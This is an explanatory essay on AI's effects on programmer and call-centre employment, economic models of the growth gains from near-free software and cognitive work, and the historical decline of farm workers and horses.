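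In other ways the conditions suited AI. Every problem came with a clear score that the researcher could check after each experiment, and most real projects have no such score. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and how they calculated it. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts could always see the score, so they might have done worse without it too. With only four problems, neither fall is statistically significant.

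These results leave open whether the chasm is growing. Opus 5.0 kept 49 per cent of its efficiency when the score was hidden and Opus 4.5 kept 40 per cent, so the newer model improved about as much on the vague version as on the clear one. The rejected papers show a gap, but one round of reviews cannot show whether it is widening. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests, which would help to settle the question.

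None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new idea, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined existing methods. The best experts did have one clear advantage, because they measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

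TasteVal gave every researcher a problem to solve, so it does not test whether AI can choose problems worth solving. Two other comparisons suggest that choosing problems is harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. That test penalises a good idea if nobody pursued it, so it partly measures how well models predict what researchers will do.

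For both research and commercial software, the evidence suggests that AI is good at achieving a clear goal, does less well when the goal is hidden, and seems weakest at deciding which goal is worth pursuing. The two fields do differ, and a start-up's customers may be easier to please than a panel of reviewers.

### Doing without paid people

Small personal programs may already need no paid labour. When Cherny was building the first version of Claude Code, he asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short program to find out, in a programming language he did not know. Someone who does this at home pays for the AI but employs nobody, and little is lost if the program fails.

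Larger products still need people, though they may not need programmers. Cherny says his team's manager, designer and product manager now all write software with AI, and that an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter were among the winners of a recent Anthropic programming contest. These people knew what they wanted, and AI supplied much of the skill they lacked. The need for human judgement therefore protects programmers only if they have better judgement than the people who used to give them instructions.

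Liability is a different kind of obstacle because better AI does not remove it. If a payroll program underpays a thousand workers, the employer has to put it right, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For this reason, firms may keep paying people to approve software. But the law could hold a firm responsible without requiring a programmer to read every line, and if AI reviewers missed fewer errors than human ones, insurers might prefer them.

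In May Cherny said that his team at Anthropic was constantly short of good engineers and was hiring as fast as it could. He also predicted that 100 times as many people would write code or direct agents to write it, though they would have a different title and might not do it full-time.

Cherny compares the change to the spread of the tractor, which was invented in the 1890s and took about 70 years to outnumber horses on American farms, though tractors had overtaken horses in total power by 1940. He expects AI to face similar delays but get through them much faster.

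Mechanised farming still needed people to drive and repair the tractors and decide what to plant. American farms still employ people today, but a far smaller share of the workforce than in 1900. Software could be solved in a similar sense, still needing human judgement indefinitely but employing far fewer programmers. Whether the number of programmers falls that far depends on how much more software people want as it gets cheaper.

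## Are programmers going the way of farm workers?

American employers had 1.4 per cent more software developers in 2025 than in 2024. The number rose from 1,693,800, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, to 1,717,800, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that the country also had more developers per head than in 2021. The Bureau put the median developer's pay at $133,080 in May 2024 and $135,980 a year later, a rise of 2.2 per cent, which roughly matched inflation.

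The Bureau's economists still expect the number of developers to grow, but by less than before. They used to forecast growth of 16 per cent from 2024 to 2034. Their latest forecast, from August 2026, is for 10 per cent from 2025 to 2035, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

These figures leave out "computer programmers", whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as a separate and much smaller occupation. Programmers mainly write and test code, while developers also find out what users need and design the system. Programmers earn less, with a median of $100,390, and an older Bureau forecast expected their numbers to fall by 9.6 per cent between 2023 and 2033. Bessen (2026) notes in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that the job title has been in decline for decades, so people who mostly write code to someone else's specification were becoming rarer long before AI could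 do that work.

Bessen counts 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His total is much higher than the official one, probably because it comes from a survey in which people describe their own jobs.

Growth has slowed, however. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) covers a wider group of occupations that rely on programming and employ 3.7 per cent of American workers. Employment in this group grew 4.9 per cent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 per cent a year afterwards.

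Some of these "coders" worked in industries that were struggling for other reasons. Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, allowed for this by calculating how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same proportion of them in its workforce. If a bank cuts its coders by 8 per cent and everyone else by 5, only the extra loss of about 3 percentage points counts as a change specific to coders. On this measure, coder employment has grown 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT, which adds up to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs after three years. Many of the people who would have held those jobs presumably found other work.

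The timing is uncertain. The gap became large only in mid-2024, but a statistical test for sudden changes detected one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. The result also lost statistical significance in about half of the checks that used a narrower or wider definition of a coder. Crane and Soto found no sudden change in coders' wages.

### Vacancies are recovering from a low point

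More recently, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that US job postings for software developers rose by almost 15 per cent between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, and mid-2026. Postings for all jobs fell by 7 per cent over the same period. But software postings were still 27.5 per cent below their pre-pandemic level in mid-2026, which implies that they were about 37 per cent below it in late February 2025.

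A job posting is only an offer to hire. One advertisement may fill several jobs or none, and a firm that is losing staff may advertise heavily without growing. AI can also make postings a worse guide to hiring if it leads employers to advertise jobs they are less serious about filling.

Indeed's researchers describe the recovery as concentrated in senior roles, which accounted for 71 per cent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 per cent (some jobs were both). But senior roles already made up 69.3 per cent of software postings in the first quarter of 2026, according to a separate Indeed Hiring Lab analysis. If the two analyses classify jobs the same way, the new postings were hardly more senior than the existing ones.

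Only 4.5 per cent of software postings were for entry-level jobs, the lowest share of any sector. Beginners looking for a first programming job in 2026 faced a shortage that mostly predated ChatGPT. Between 2019 and 2025, the entry-level share of technology postings fell by little more than 1 percentage point, while the share for people with a few years' experience fell by 7.7 points.

### The youngest workers

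In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked employment using payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022.

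They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers. This shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

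Software developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the payroll figures every month, reports a large fall in employment for developers aged 22 to 25, modest falls for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) puts the fall among young developers at 20 per cent. Measured the same way, employment of young people across all exposed occupations fell by 11 per cent, so young developers seem to have done considerably worse than other young people in exposed work. The 19 per cent above is not comparable with these figures because it measures a shortfall against other young workers.

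Employers did this mainly by hiring fewer young people. After 2022, young workers became less likely to quit or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where they mostly work alongside it.

Base pay differed little between exposed and other occupations. Young developers were a slight exception, as their pay grew faster than older developers' pay for a time. Graduates may have become scarcer, or firms may have stopped hiring the lower-paid ones, which would have raised the average. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

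### How much of this is AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The most serious difficulty is that occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates, who may be struggling for reasons other than AI. In the study's preferred sample, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The gap shrinks to 9 points when the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. In another sample it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

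It is hard to say which figure is better. If AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. But if disrupted schooling during the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

The sample is also unrepresentative, since it favours large firms that have survived. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The second figure could easily be zero. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, which employ at least half of all developers, the gap is nearly the same in both, at 23 and 21 points. The payroll data may therefore overstate the gap nationally but be roughly right about software.

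A common alternative explanation, that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped, does not account for the decline since November 2022. Young workers in exposed occupations gained 13 points on their peers between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, and had lost those 13 points by November 2022. A return to normal would have ended there, but the decline has continued for more than three years, bringing the total loss since the middle of 2020 to 30 points.

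That argument is about exposed occupations in general and is weaker for software. Crane and Soto note that postings for developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023. That was too early and too sudden for AI to be the likely main cause. Employment in the industries that rely most on coders is also about where one would expect, given their growth before the pandemic and the slowdown since then in other fast-growing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost the same gap when they left out computer occupations. This is good evidence that something is also affecting young accountants and clerks, but it cannot show why firms stopped hiring young programmers.

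Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before the decline. In the payroll study, allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the gap. But the measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect on software start-ups, many of which depended on cheap money from investors. A change in US tax law in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ, because firms could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they paid it. The evidence is mixed on whether this reduced spending on research.

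In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen themselves attribute part of the early decline to causes other than AI. When they allowed for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the fall in young people's employment became statistically significant only in 2024. They added that the steep fall for young developers had several causes. A reasonable reading is that the end of the hiring boom and higher interest rates caused most of the early decline in software jobs, and that AI has become a more important reason for weak hiring since 2024.

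The latest figures cover white-collar work as a whole. In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers also attribute the gap to reduced hiring and think interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom may explain part of it (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

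### What do the figures imply about demand for software?

Bessen thinks developers have kept their jobs because demand for software is elastic. He estimates that output per developer grew by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 per cent a year between 2003 and 2022, and that software output has been growing by about 9.3 per cent a year. If output also grew at that rate after 2022, and only because software became cheaper, purchases rose by about 1.55 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in productivity. Assuming prices fell in step with productivity, that is a price elasticity of about 1.55, well above one, the level at which higher productivity starts to create jobs.

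But people also buy more software for reasons unrelated to its price. Their incomes rise, they move more of their business online, or they need new programs to make use of AI. Bessen's figures cannot separate this growth from the effect of lower prices, and the answer depends heavily on how large it is:

| Yearly growth in demand unrelated to price | Implied price elasticity | Effect of rising productivity on jobs |
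|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.55 | +3.3% a year |
| 3% | 1.05 | +0.3% a year |
| 5% | 0.72 | −1.7% a year |

The number of developers grows by 3.3 per cent a year in every row. In the first row, better tools create all of the new jobs. In the last, they destroy jobs, but growth in other demand more than makes up for the loss. If that growth then slowed to 1 per cent a year, employment would keep growing in the first case and start to fall in the last.

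The slowdown Crane and Soto found is also hard to explain by elasticity alone. According to Bessen, productivity growth rose by 2.1 percentage points after 2022. Even if cheaper software brought in no extra sales, this faster productivity growth would slow employment growth by only 2.1 points a year, less than the 3.2 points Crane and Soto found. The comparison is rough because the two studies define the occupation differently. It suggests that productivity rose faster than Bessen measured, that other causes contributed, or that firms held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve. Crane and Soto think the last explanation is possible, since a firm that expects to need fewer coders soon has good reason not to hire them now.

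The past is also a limited guide because demand can become less elastic, as it did for cloth once people had plenty of clothes. Bessen points out that output per developer has risen by 150 per cent since 2003 while employment grew, and he doubts that a further 50 per cent rise would reduce employment. His argument is persuasive for a 50 per cent improvement, but much less so for a tenfold one, which could meet most of the remaining demand, or for software that needs no human labour.

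Using a single elasticity also assumes that all developers are alike. If AI does the work of beginners and makes experienced developers more productive, cheaper software could raise demand for experienced developers while employers stop hiring beginners. The total number of developers could then keep growing for years even though very few people could enter the occupation.

### Call centres

Customer service is about as exposed to AI as software, but demand for it is probably much less elastic. Companies may commission many more programs if the price halves, but customers will not ring about missing parcels twice as often just because each call costs the company half as much. If the elasticity is 0.2, a 10 per cent rise in the number of calls each worker can handle reduces employment by about 7 per cent.

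Call-centre employment has started to fall, though slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts the number of workers worldwide at 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in no previous quarter since the series began in 2009. The decline is about 2 per cent a year, close to the long-run rate at which farming's share of American workers fell. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

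Some countries are still adding jobs. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That industry also does computing and back-office work, so it can grow even if call-centre jobs fall. American companies have also continued to move work abroad. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports the economist Torsten Slok's argument that AI is helping the offshore industry to grow. A Philippine call centre can gain customers from an American one even while the world needs fewer call-centre workers in total.

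The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* forecasts that the number of customer service representatives in America will fall over the decade while the number of developers rises. So far, payroll data show fewer young workers and more older ones in both occupations. If demand for software is more elastic than demand for customer service, total employment in the two occupations should move further apart as AI improves.

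### Fewer people coming in

In farming, too, lower recruitment could account for the twentieth-century decline in workers, because retirements with no new recruits would have cut their number faster. The total number of software developers is still rising, but employers have begun to recruit fewer young people.

Firms could reduce their programming staff quite quickly by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the next decade, of which growth accounts for only about 18,500. The rest replace people who retire or change occupation, about 4.5 per cent of developers and testers each year. If firms stopped hiring, they would lose about a fifth of these workers in five years without dismissing anyone. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology suggests that firms might prefer this because dismissals are expensive,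 damage morale, and lose the practical knowledge that employees need to use AI well.

Many young people left farming because industry offered them better pay, so a fall in farm recruitment was often good news for them. The young workers in the payroll study seem to have had fewer good alternatives. Exposed occupations employed 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, and their decline took about 6 percentage points off total employment in that age group. Growth in less exposed occupations offset only about two-thirds of this loss, though some of the missing workers may have joined firms outside the sample, especially new businesses.

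Students are responding by turning away from computing. Undergraduate enrolment in the subject at American colleges fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 per cent, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Over two years, computing courses have lost 18 per cent of their undergraduates and 27 per cent of their graduate students.

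AI is probably not the main reason for the larger fall. *International Student Enrollment Down 9% in Fall 2026* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the number of international graduate students in the United States fell by 15 per cent across all subjects in autumn 2026. KQED blames an earlier drop, mostly in master's programmes, on federal policies that disrupted student visas and on cancelled research funding. A researcher at the Clearinghouse told KQED that both the loss of international students and the rise of AI were shifting enrolment away from computing. The undergraduate figures are the better sign of what young Americans expect from the occupation.

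These students are reacting to the job market of 2025 and 2026, but most of those who started a degree in autumn 2026 will not look for work until about 2030. If demand for software proves elastic, employers may be short of developers by then and have to pay them more. If it does not, the students who chose another subject will be like the many farmers' children who took up other work instead of farming.

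## What would almost free software do to the wider economy?

If software became free and unlimited, total American output might rise by only about 2 per cent. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reaches this figure with a model of how different kinds of work depend on one another. In the model, the gain to the rest of the economy depends mostly on how much work software cannot do.

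The paper is an unfinished draft. Jones and Tonetti released versions in January, March and May 2026, and some of the numbers changed a good deal between versions.

### Weak links

Suppose a clinic sees eight patients a day, and each patient requires an hour of paperwork from a clerk and an hour's examination by a doctor. If software does all the paperwork in a second, the clinic still sees eight patients a day, because each examination still takes the doctor an hour. Economists call a task like the examination a "weak link", because it limits total output even if more of the other tasks get done.

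Most work is less rigid than this. Better paperwork might let the doctor skip some questions and see a few more people. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, is between tasks instead of goods. It is zero in the rigid clinic, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 for the whole economy in the March version of their paper. If paperwork and examinations each make up half of the clinic's costs and σ is 0.3, doubling the paperwork done raises the clinic's output by 25 per cent. Ten times as much raises it by 34 per cent, and an infinite amount by 35 per cent.

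The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring theory", named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the same reasoning to computing. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, partly because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

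### The gain from free software

Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The formula is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5. Let X be the amount of software and Y the amount of everything else, and set both to 1 at the start. Total output is then:

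1 / (s/X + (1 − s)/Y)

This also equals 1 at the start. If X becomes infinite, s/X falls to zero and output rises to 1/(1 − s). Software makes up about 2 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces in a year, so output would rise to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely at a computer. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which makes s one-third. The formula gives these gains:

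| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Free software (s = 2%) | Free cognitive work (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

(The paper prints 18 per cent for cognitive work at 0.3, but the formula gives 19.) If σ were 1, the gain would be infinite in both columns, because the economy could do without any one task.

The effect for software is small at every value of σ in the table. For cognitive work, it ranges from a modest improvement to more than a tripling of output, so any single figure depends on the σ chosen. Jones's published article, as Conversable Economist summarises it, gives a gain of 19 per cent from automating half of all inputs, which is the figure the formula produces when σ is 0.2.

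The estimate of software's share of GDP is also rough. Jones and Tonetti base it on the output of American publishing industries, which include software firms and made up less than 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2021. That figure leaves out the many programmers who work for banks, hospitals and other employers outside the software industry. But even if the true share were 4 per cent, the gain with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 would be only about 4 per cent.

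These are one-time gains. A 50 per cent increase spread over ten years would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which would then return to its old rate. Jones and Tonetti's slides, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), list two other simplifications. The calculation keeps the set of automated tasks fixed, so free software takes over no work that people do today, and it does not make research faster. It also keeps the output of all other tasks the same, as if the people replaced by software did nothing afterwards.

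### Farming and software since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much automation has contributed to growth in the past. They used total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment cannot account for. Their figures for software cover the publishing industries:

| | Farming, 1950–2021 | Software, 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | 2.0% | 3.2% |
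| Productivity growth per year | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| How much faster machines improved than people, per year | at least 3.2 points | at least 3.8 points |
| Growth lost per year if automation had stopped at the start | at least 0.9 points | at least 0.9 points |
| Lost growth as a share of productivity growth | at least 28% | at least 50% |

At these rates, machines took over about three-quarters of the farm tasks that people still did in 1950, and over 60 per cent of the software tasks that people still did in 1987. The rate in software also rose over the period.

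A farmer switches from workers to a harvester when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not make the farm more productive. The gain comes later, because harvesters improve each year while the workers would have stayed much the same. In a webinar summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti attribute around half of past growth to automation, including these later improvements.

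Jones and Tonetti tested this by imagining that automation had stopped in 1950 for farming and in 1987 for software. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Owners of capital actually received 66 per cent of farming's income in 2021. They calculate that capital owners would have received at most 13 per cent if automation had stopped in 1950.

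The two industries lost the same amount of growth, but this was a larger share of software's total. Up to 1.5 points of farming's 3.3 per cent came from sources other than machines outpacing people, which could include better crop varieties, while almost none of software's growth came from other sources. The periods also differ in length, and a longer freeze usually removes more growth, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

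The weakest part of this research is its measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises published sources, to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. In the January version of their paper, they called this the key "weak link" in their results and said they planned to improve it. If the true automation rates were half of ChatGPT's estimates, the data would no longer show that machines had improved faster than people in software.

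The other uncertain input is σ, whose value Jones and Tonetti assume. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the share of growth lost in farming from 22 to 39 per cent and in software from 25 to 95 per cent, so the farming result is much less sensitive to σ.

They chose a low value for two reasons. Most estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ in their model must be lower than this because those estimates also include the effect of automating new tasks. Evidence on computers also suggests a low value. The share of American business income that went to owners of computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though firms now have vastly more computing power. If computing could easily replace other things, its share should have grown as it got cheaper.

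### Two simulations of the future

To study growth over decades, Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again. Free software can therefore speed up research in this model, an effect the simple formula ruled out.

In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

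In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income cannot actually be infinite, so this result is best read as extremely fast growth that continues until something outside the model, such as energy or land, limits it. The dates are not forecasts, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the long-run American rate.

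Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, which is approximately:

Φ ≈ (p + x/(1 − σ)) / G

Here p is how fast people improve at their tasks, which is assumed to be 0.5 per cent a year. The automation rate is x, and G is the initial growth rate of total output, 3 per cent. If Φ is above one, growth eventually explodes. In the first simulation, x is 1.7 per cent and Φ is just below one, so growth would eventually settle at 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long time. In the second, x is about 4 per cent and Φ is about 2, so growth eventually explodes.

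The long-run result is therefore very sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti's January version set σ at 0.5, which made Φ 1.40, and growth exploded even if AI only continued past trends. Projections for the next few decades changed much less. The January version put the gain in incomes by 2060 at 19 per cent rather than 13. Jones's slides from May 2026 put it at 15 per cent and also make the fast simulation faster.

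In the simulations, labour's long-run share of income also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. The share falls to zero if they can, but eventually rises to 100 per cent if 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, because people then do the only work that is still scarce. In the first simulation, growth follows almost the same path for about 75 years in either case, so workers could not tell from healthy growth which outcome to expect.

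Jones thinks weak links could also make the harms from AI arrive sooner than the benefits. Making everyone much richer requires improving nearly all of the links, whereas an attacker has to break only one. Someone could use an AI that is excellent at writing software to hack the financial system before most incomes had changed much.

### Is software's share of costs the right starting point?

The 2 per cent figure describes an economy where software is expensive. A small bakery does not commission a program to plan its deliveries, because programmers cost too much. If such programs were free, software could take over work that now counts as scheduling, bookkeeping or management. If software reached tasks worth 10 per cent of all costs, the formula would give a gain of 11 per cent when σ is 0.5 and 5 per cent when σ is 0.3. These gains are several times the original estimate but still modest.

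The history of computers is the best reply to this objection. Computing also became extremely cheap and people found many new uses for it, yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year. But Jones accepts that growth might have slowed without computers and earlier inventions, in which case they contributed a great deal. The falling share of income that goes to computers doesn't settle the question either, because it measures what their owners earn rather than everything that cheap computing makes possible.

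Free software might also lead to entirely new products. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks in their model and treat an invention as a better way of doing one of them. A tractor with satellite guidance, for example, is a new way to till the soil. They explain that in a world of weak links, adding a new essential task could lower output, because one more thing would have to go right. They also tried a version in which inventors create new goods, but found it far more complicated, with many of the same predictions. This is a fair reason to keep the model simple, but it means that readers can learn little from the published figures about products nobody has thought of yet.

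### Will software remove the other weak links?

A more serious objection is that software could help people automate the work that now limits output. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says the economist's model contains nothing specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, if a shortage of electricians were holding back the whole economy, anyone who automated electrical work could make a fortune, and researchers would concentrate on it.

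Coey also points out that the model cannot represent AI improving itself. In the model, research speeds up only as total output grows, which happens slowly. But an AI company can use this year's AI to build next year's without waiting for the rest of the economy. METR has tentatively found that help from AI explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this is already happening, at least for well-defined tasks.

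Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model. This would be a smaller change than it sounds, because Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people at any task where machines are cheap enough. The important difference is that a company can copy an AI system far more quickly than it can build a factory, and the model has no separate rule for this kind of growth.

Coey was responding to the January version, which had no simulation based on the computer industry. The fast simulation in the March version partly answers the criticism that the model rules out a break with the past. But it still does not let researchers target particular weak links, and it treats ideas about AI like any other ideas.

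The blog Bayesian Investor makes a similar objection about robots. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match a typical person at physical work by about 2030, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest simulation. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep doing some tasks, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If robots can do these tasks by 2030, the remaining weak links will be things like energy, and the scarcity of human labour will no longer slow growth.

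This would follow if the prediction about robots were right, but that is a big assumption. Bayesian Investor bases it partly on how rapidly METR's time horizons have lengthened. Those horizons mostly measure software work, and they are far shorter for physical tasks such as making coffee. Jones's own example is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the Pentagon's research agency held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. Robots may improve much faster than self-driving cars did, since AI is far better now, but they still have to be built and installed.

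The elasticity of substitution might also rise over time. A bank in 1990 could not replace its branches with software, because customers needed somewhere to pay in cheques. Over the following decades banks and customers changed how they did things, and many branches became unnecessary. If firms can redesign their products around whatever is cheap, a value of σ that fits one decade may be too low for the next three. For cognitive work, a rise in σ from 0.3 to 0.75 would increase the gain from 19 per cent to 238 per cent.

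Jones and Tonetti partly allow for this. As machines take over more tasks in their model, capital as a whole becomes a better substitute for labour. But the elasticity of substitution between tasks stays fixed within the model, and they have lowered its value in successive versions. They used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and Bayesian Investor reports a version that used 0.2.

Disagreements like these seem to matter more than disagreements about how fast AI is improving. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Two people could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still expect very different economic growth.

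### Cheap food and cheap software

Food also became much cheaper to produce, and the largest benefit was probably that this freed people to do other work. Besides cheaper groceries, households gained the cars, schools and hospitals that former farm workers and their children could build and staff.

Jones and Tonetti's formula leaves out this second gain, though their simulations include it. To add it back, one can multiply the formula's result by the factor by which the output of all other tasks grows. Suppose 40 of 100 workers farm, and farming then becomes infinitely productive. If σ is 0.3 and the 40 farmers stay idle, total output rises by 24 per cent. If they join the other 60 workers and are just as productive, the output of all other tasks rises by two-thirds, and total output more than doubles.

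The same calculation for software and cognitive work, treating labour as the only cost, gives these results:

| What becomes free | Share of costs | Gain if released workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 78% |
| Farming, with 40% of workers | 40% | 24% | 107% |

Almost free software would on its own do little to help or harm the economy, because it would release so few workers for other jobs. The Baumol effect would also limit the gain, as spending shifted towards work whose productivity was still growing slowly.

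The effect of free cognitive work would be much closer in scale to that of cheap food, but most of the gain in the table depends on accountants, lawyers and programmers being useful in the remaining jobs, such as nursing, building and repair. They would also need tools, vehicles and premises, which the calculation ignores. If they were only half as productive as existing workers in those jobs, the gain would be 49 per cent instead of 78.

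## Could human labour lose its value, as the horse's did?

The number of horses and mules in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026). Railways replaced the stagecoach in those years, but people still needed horses to reach the stations, and growing cities needed them for carts, cabs and omnibuses. Then cars, lorries and tractors spread, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms.

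Published counts differ because they cover different animals. Olmstead and Rhode give these figures:

| Animals counted | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| All horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918, the peak) | under 3 million (1960) |
| Farm horses and mules aged three or over | 20.7 million (1923, the peak) | under 3 million (1960) |
| Horses off farms | 3.45 million (1910) | 0.38 million (1925) |

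Albrecht's total for 1920 probably combines about 25 million animals on farms with about 2 million in cities and mines. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe a sixfold rise between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, though that is about five times Albrecht's figure for 1840. Every series later fell by at least 85 per cent. The fall took about 15 years in the cities and 40 on the farms.

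Feeding horses also took a lot of land, about 93 million acres of cropland in 1915. Farm animals alone ate the output of more than a fifth of the country's harvested cropland that year. By 1960 horse feed took up only 5 million acres. Farmers used the freed land to grow food for people, which probably lowered crop prices, including the price of feed, and so helped horses compete with tractors for longer.

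The horse population shrank because breeders produced fewer foals. The real price of a grown horse more than halved between 1915 and 1925, and a 10 per cent fall in the price relative to the cost of rearing a foal eventually reduced breeding by 7 to 9 per cent. By 1931 breeders were producing about half as many foals as the country needed to keep the number of horses steady. Few owners killed healthy horses to replace them. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 per cent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses.

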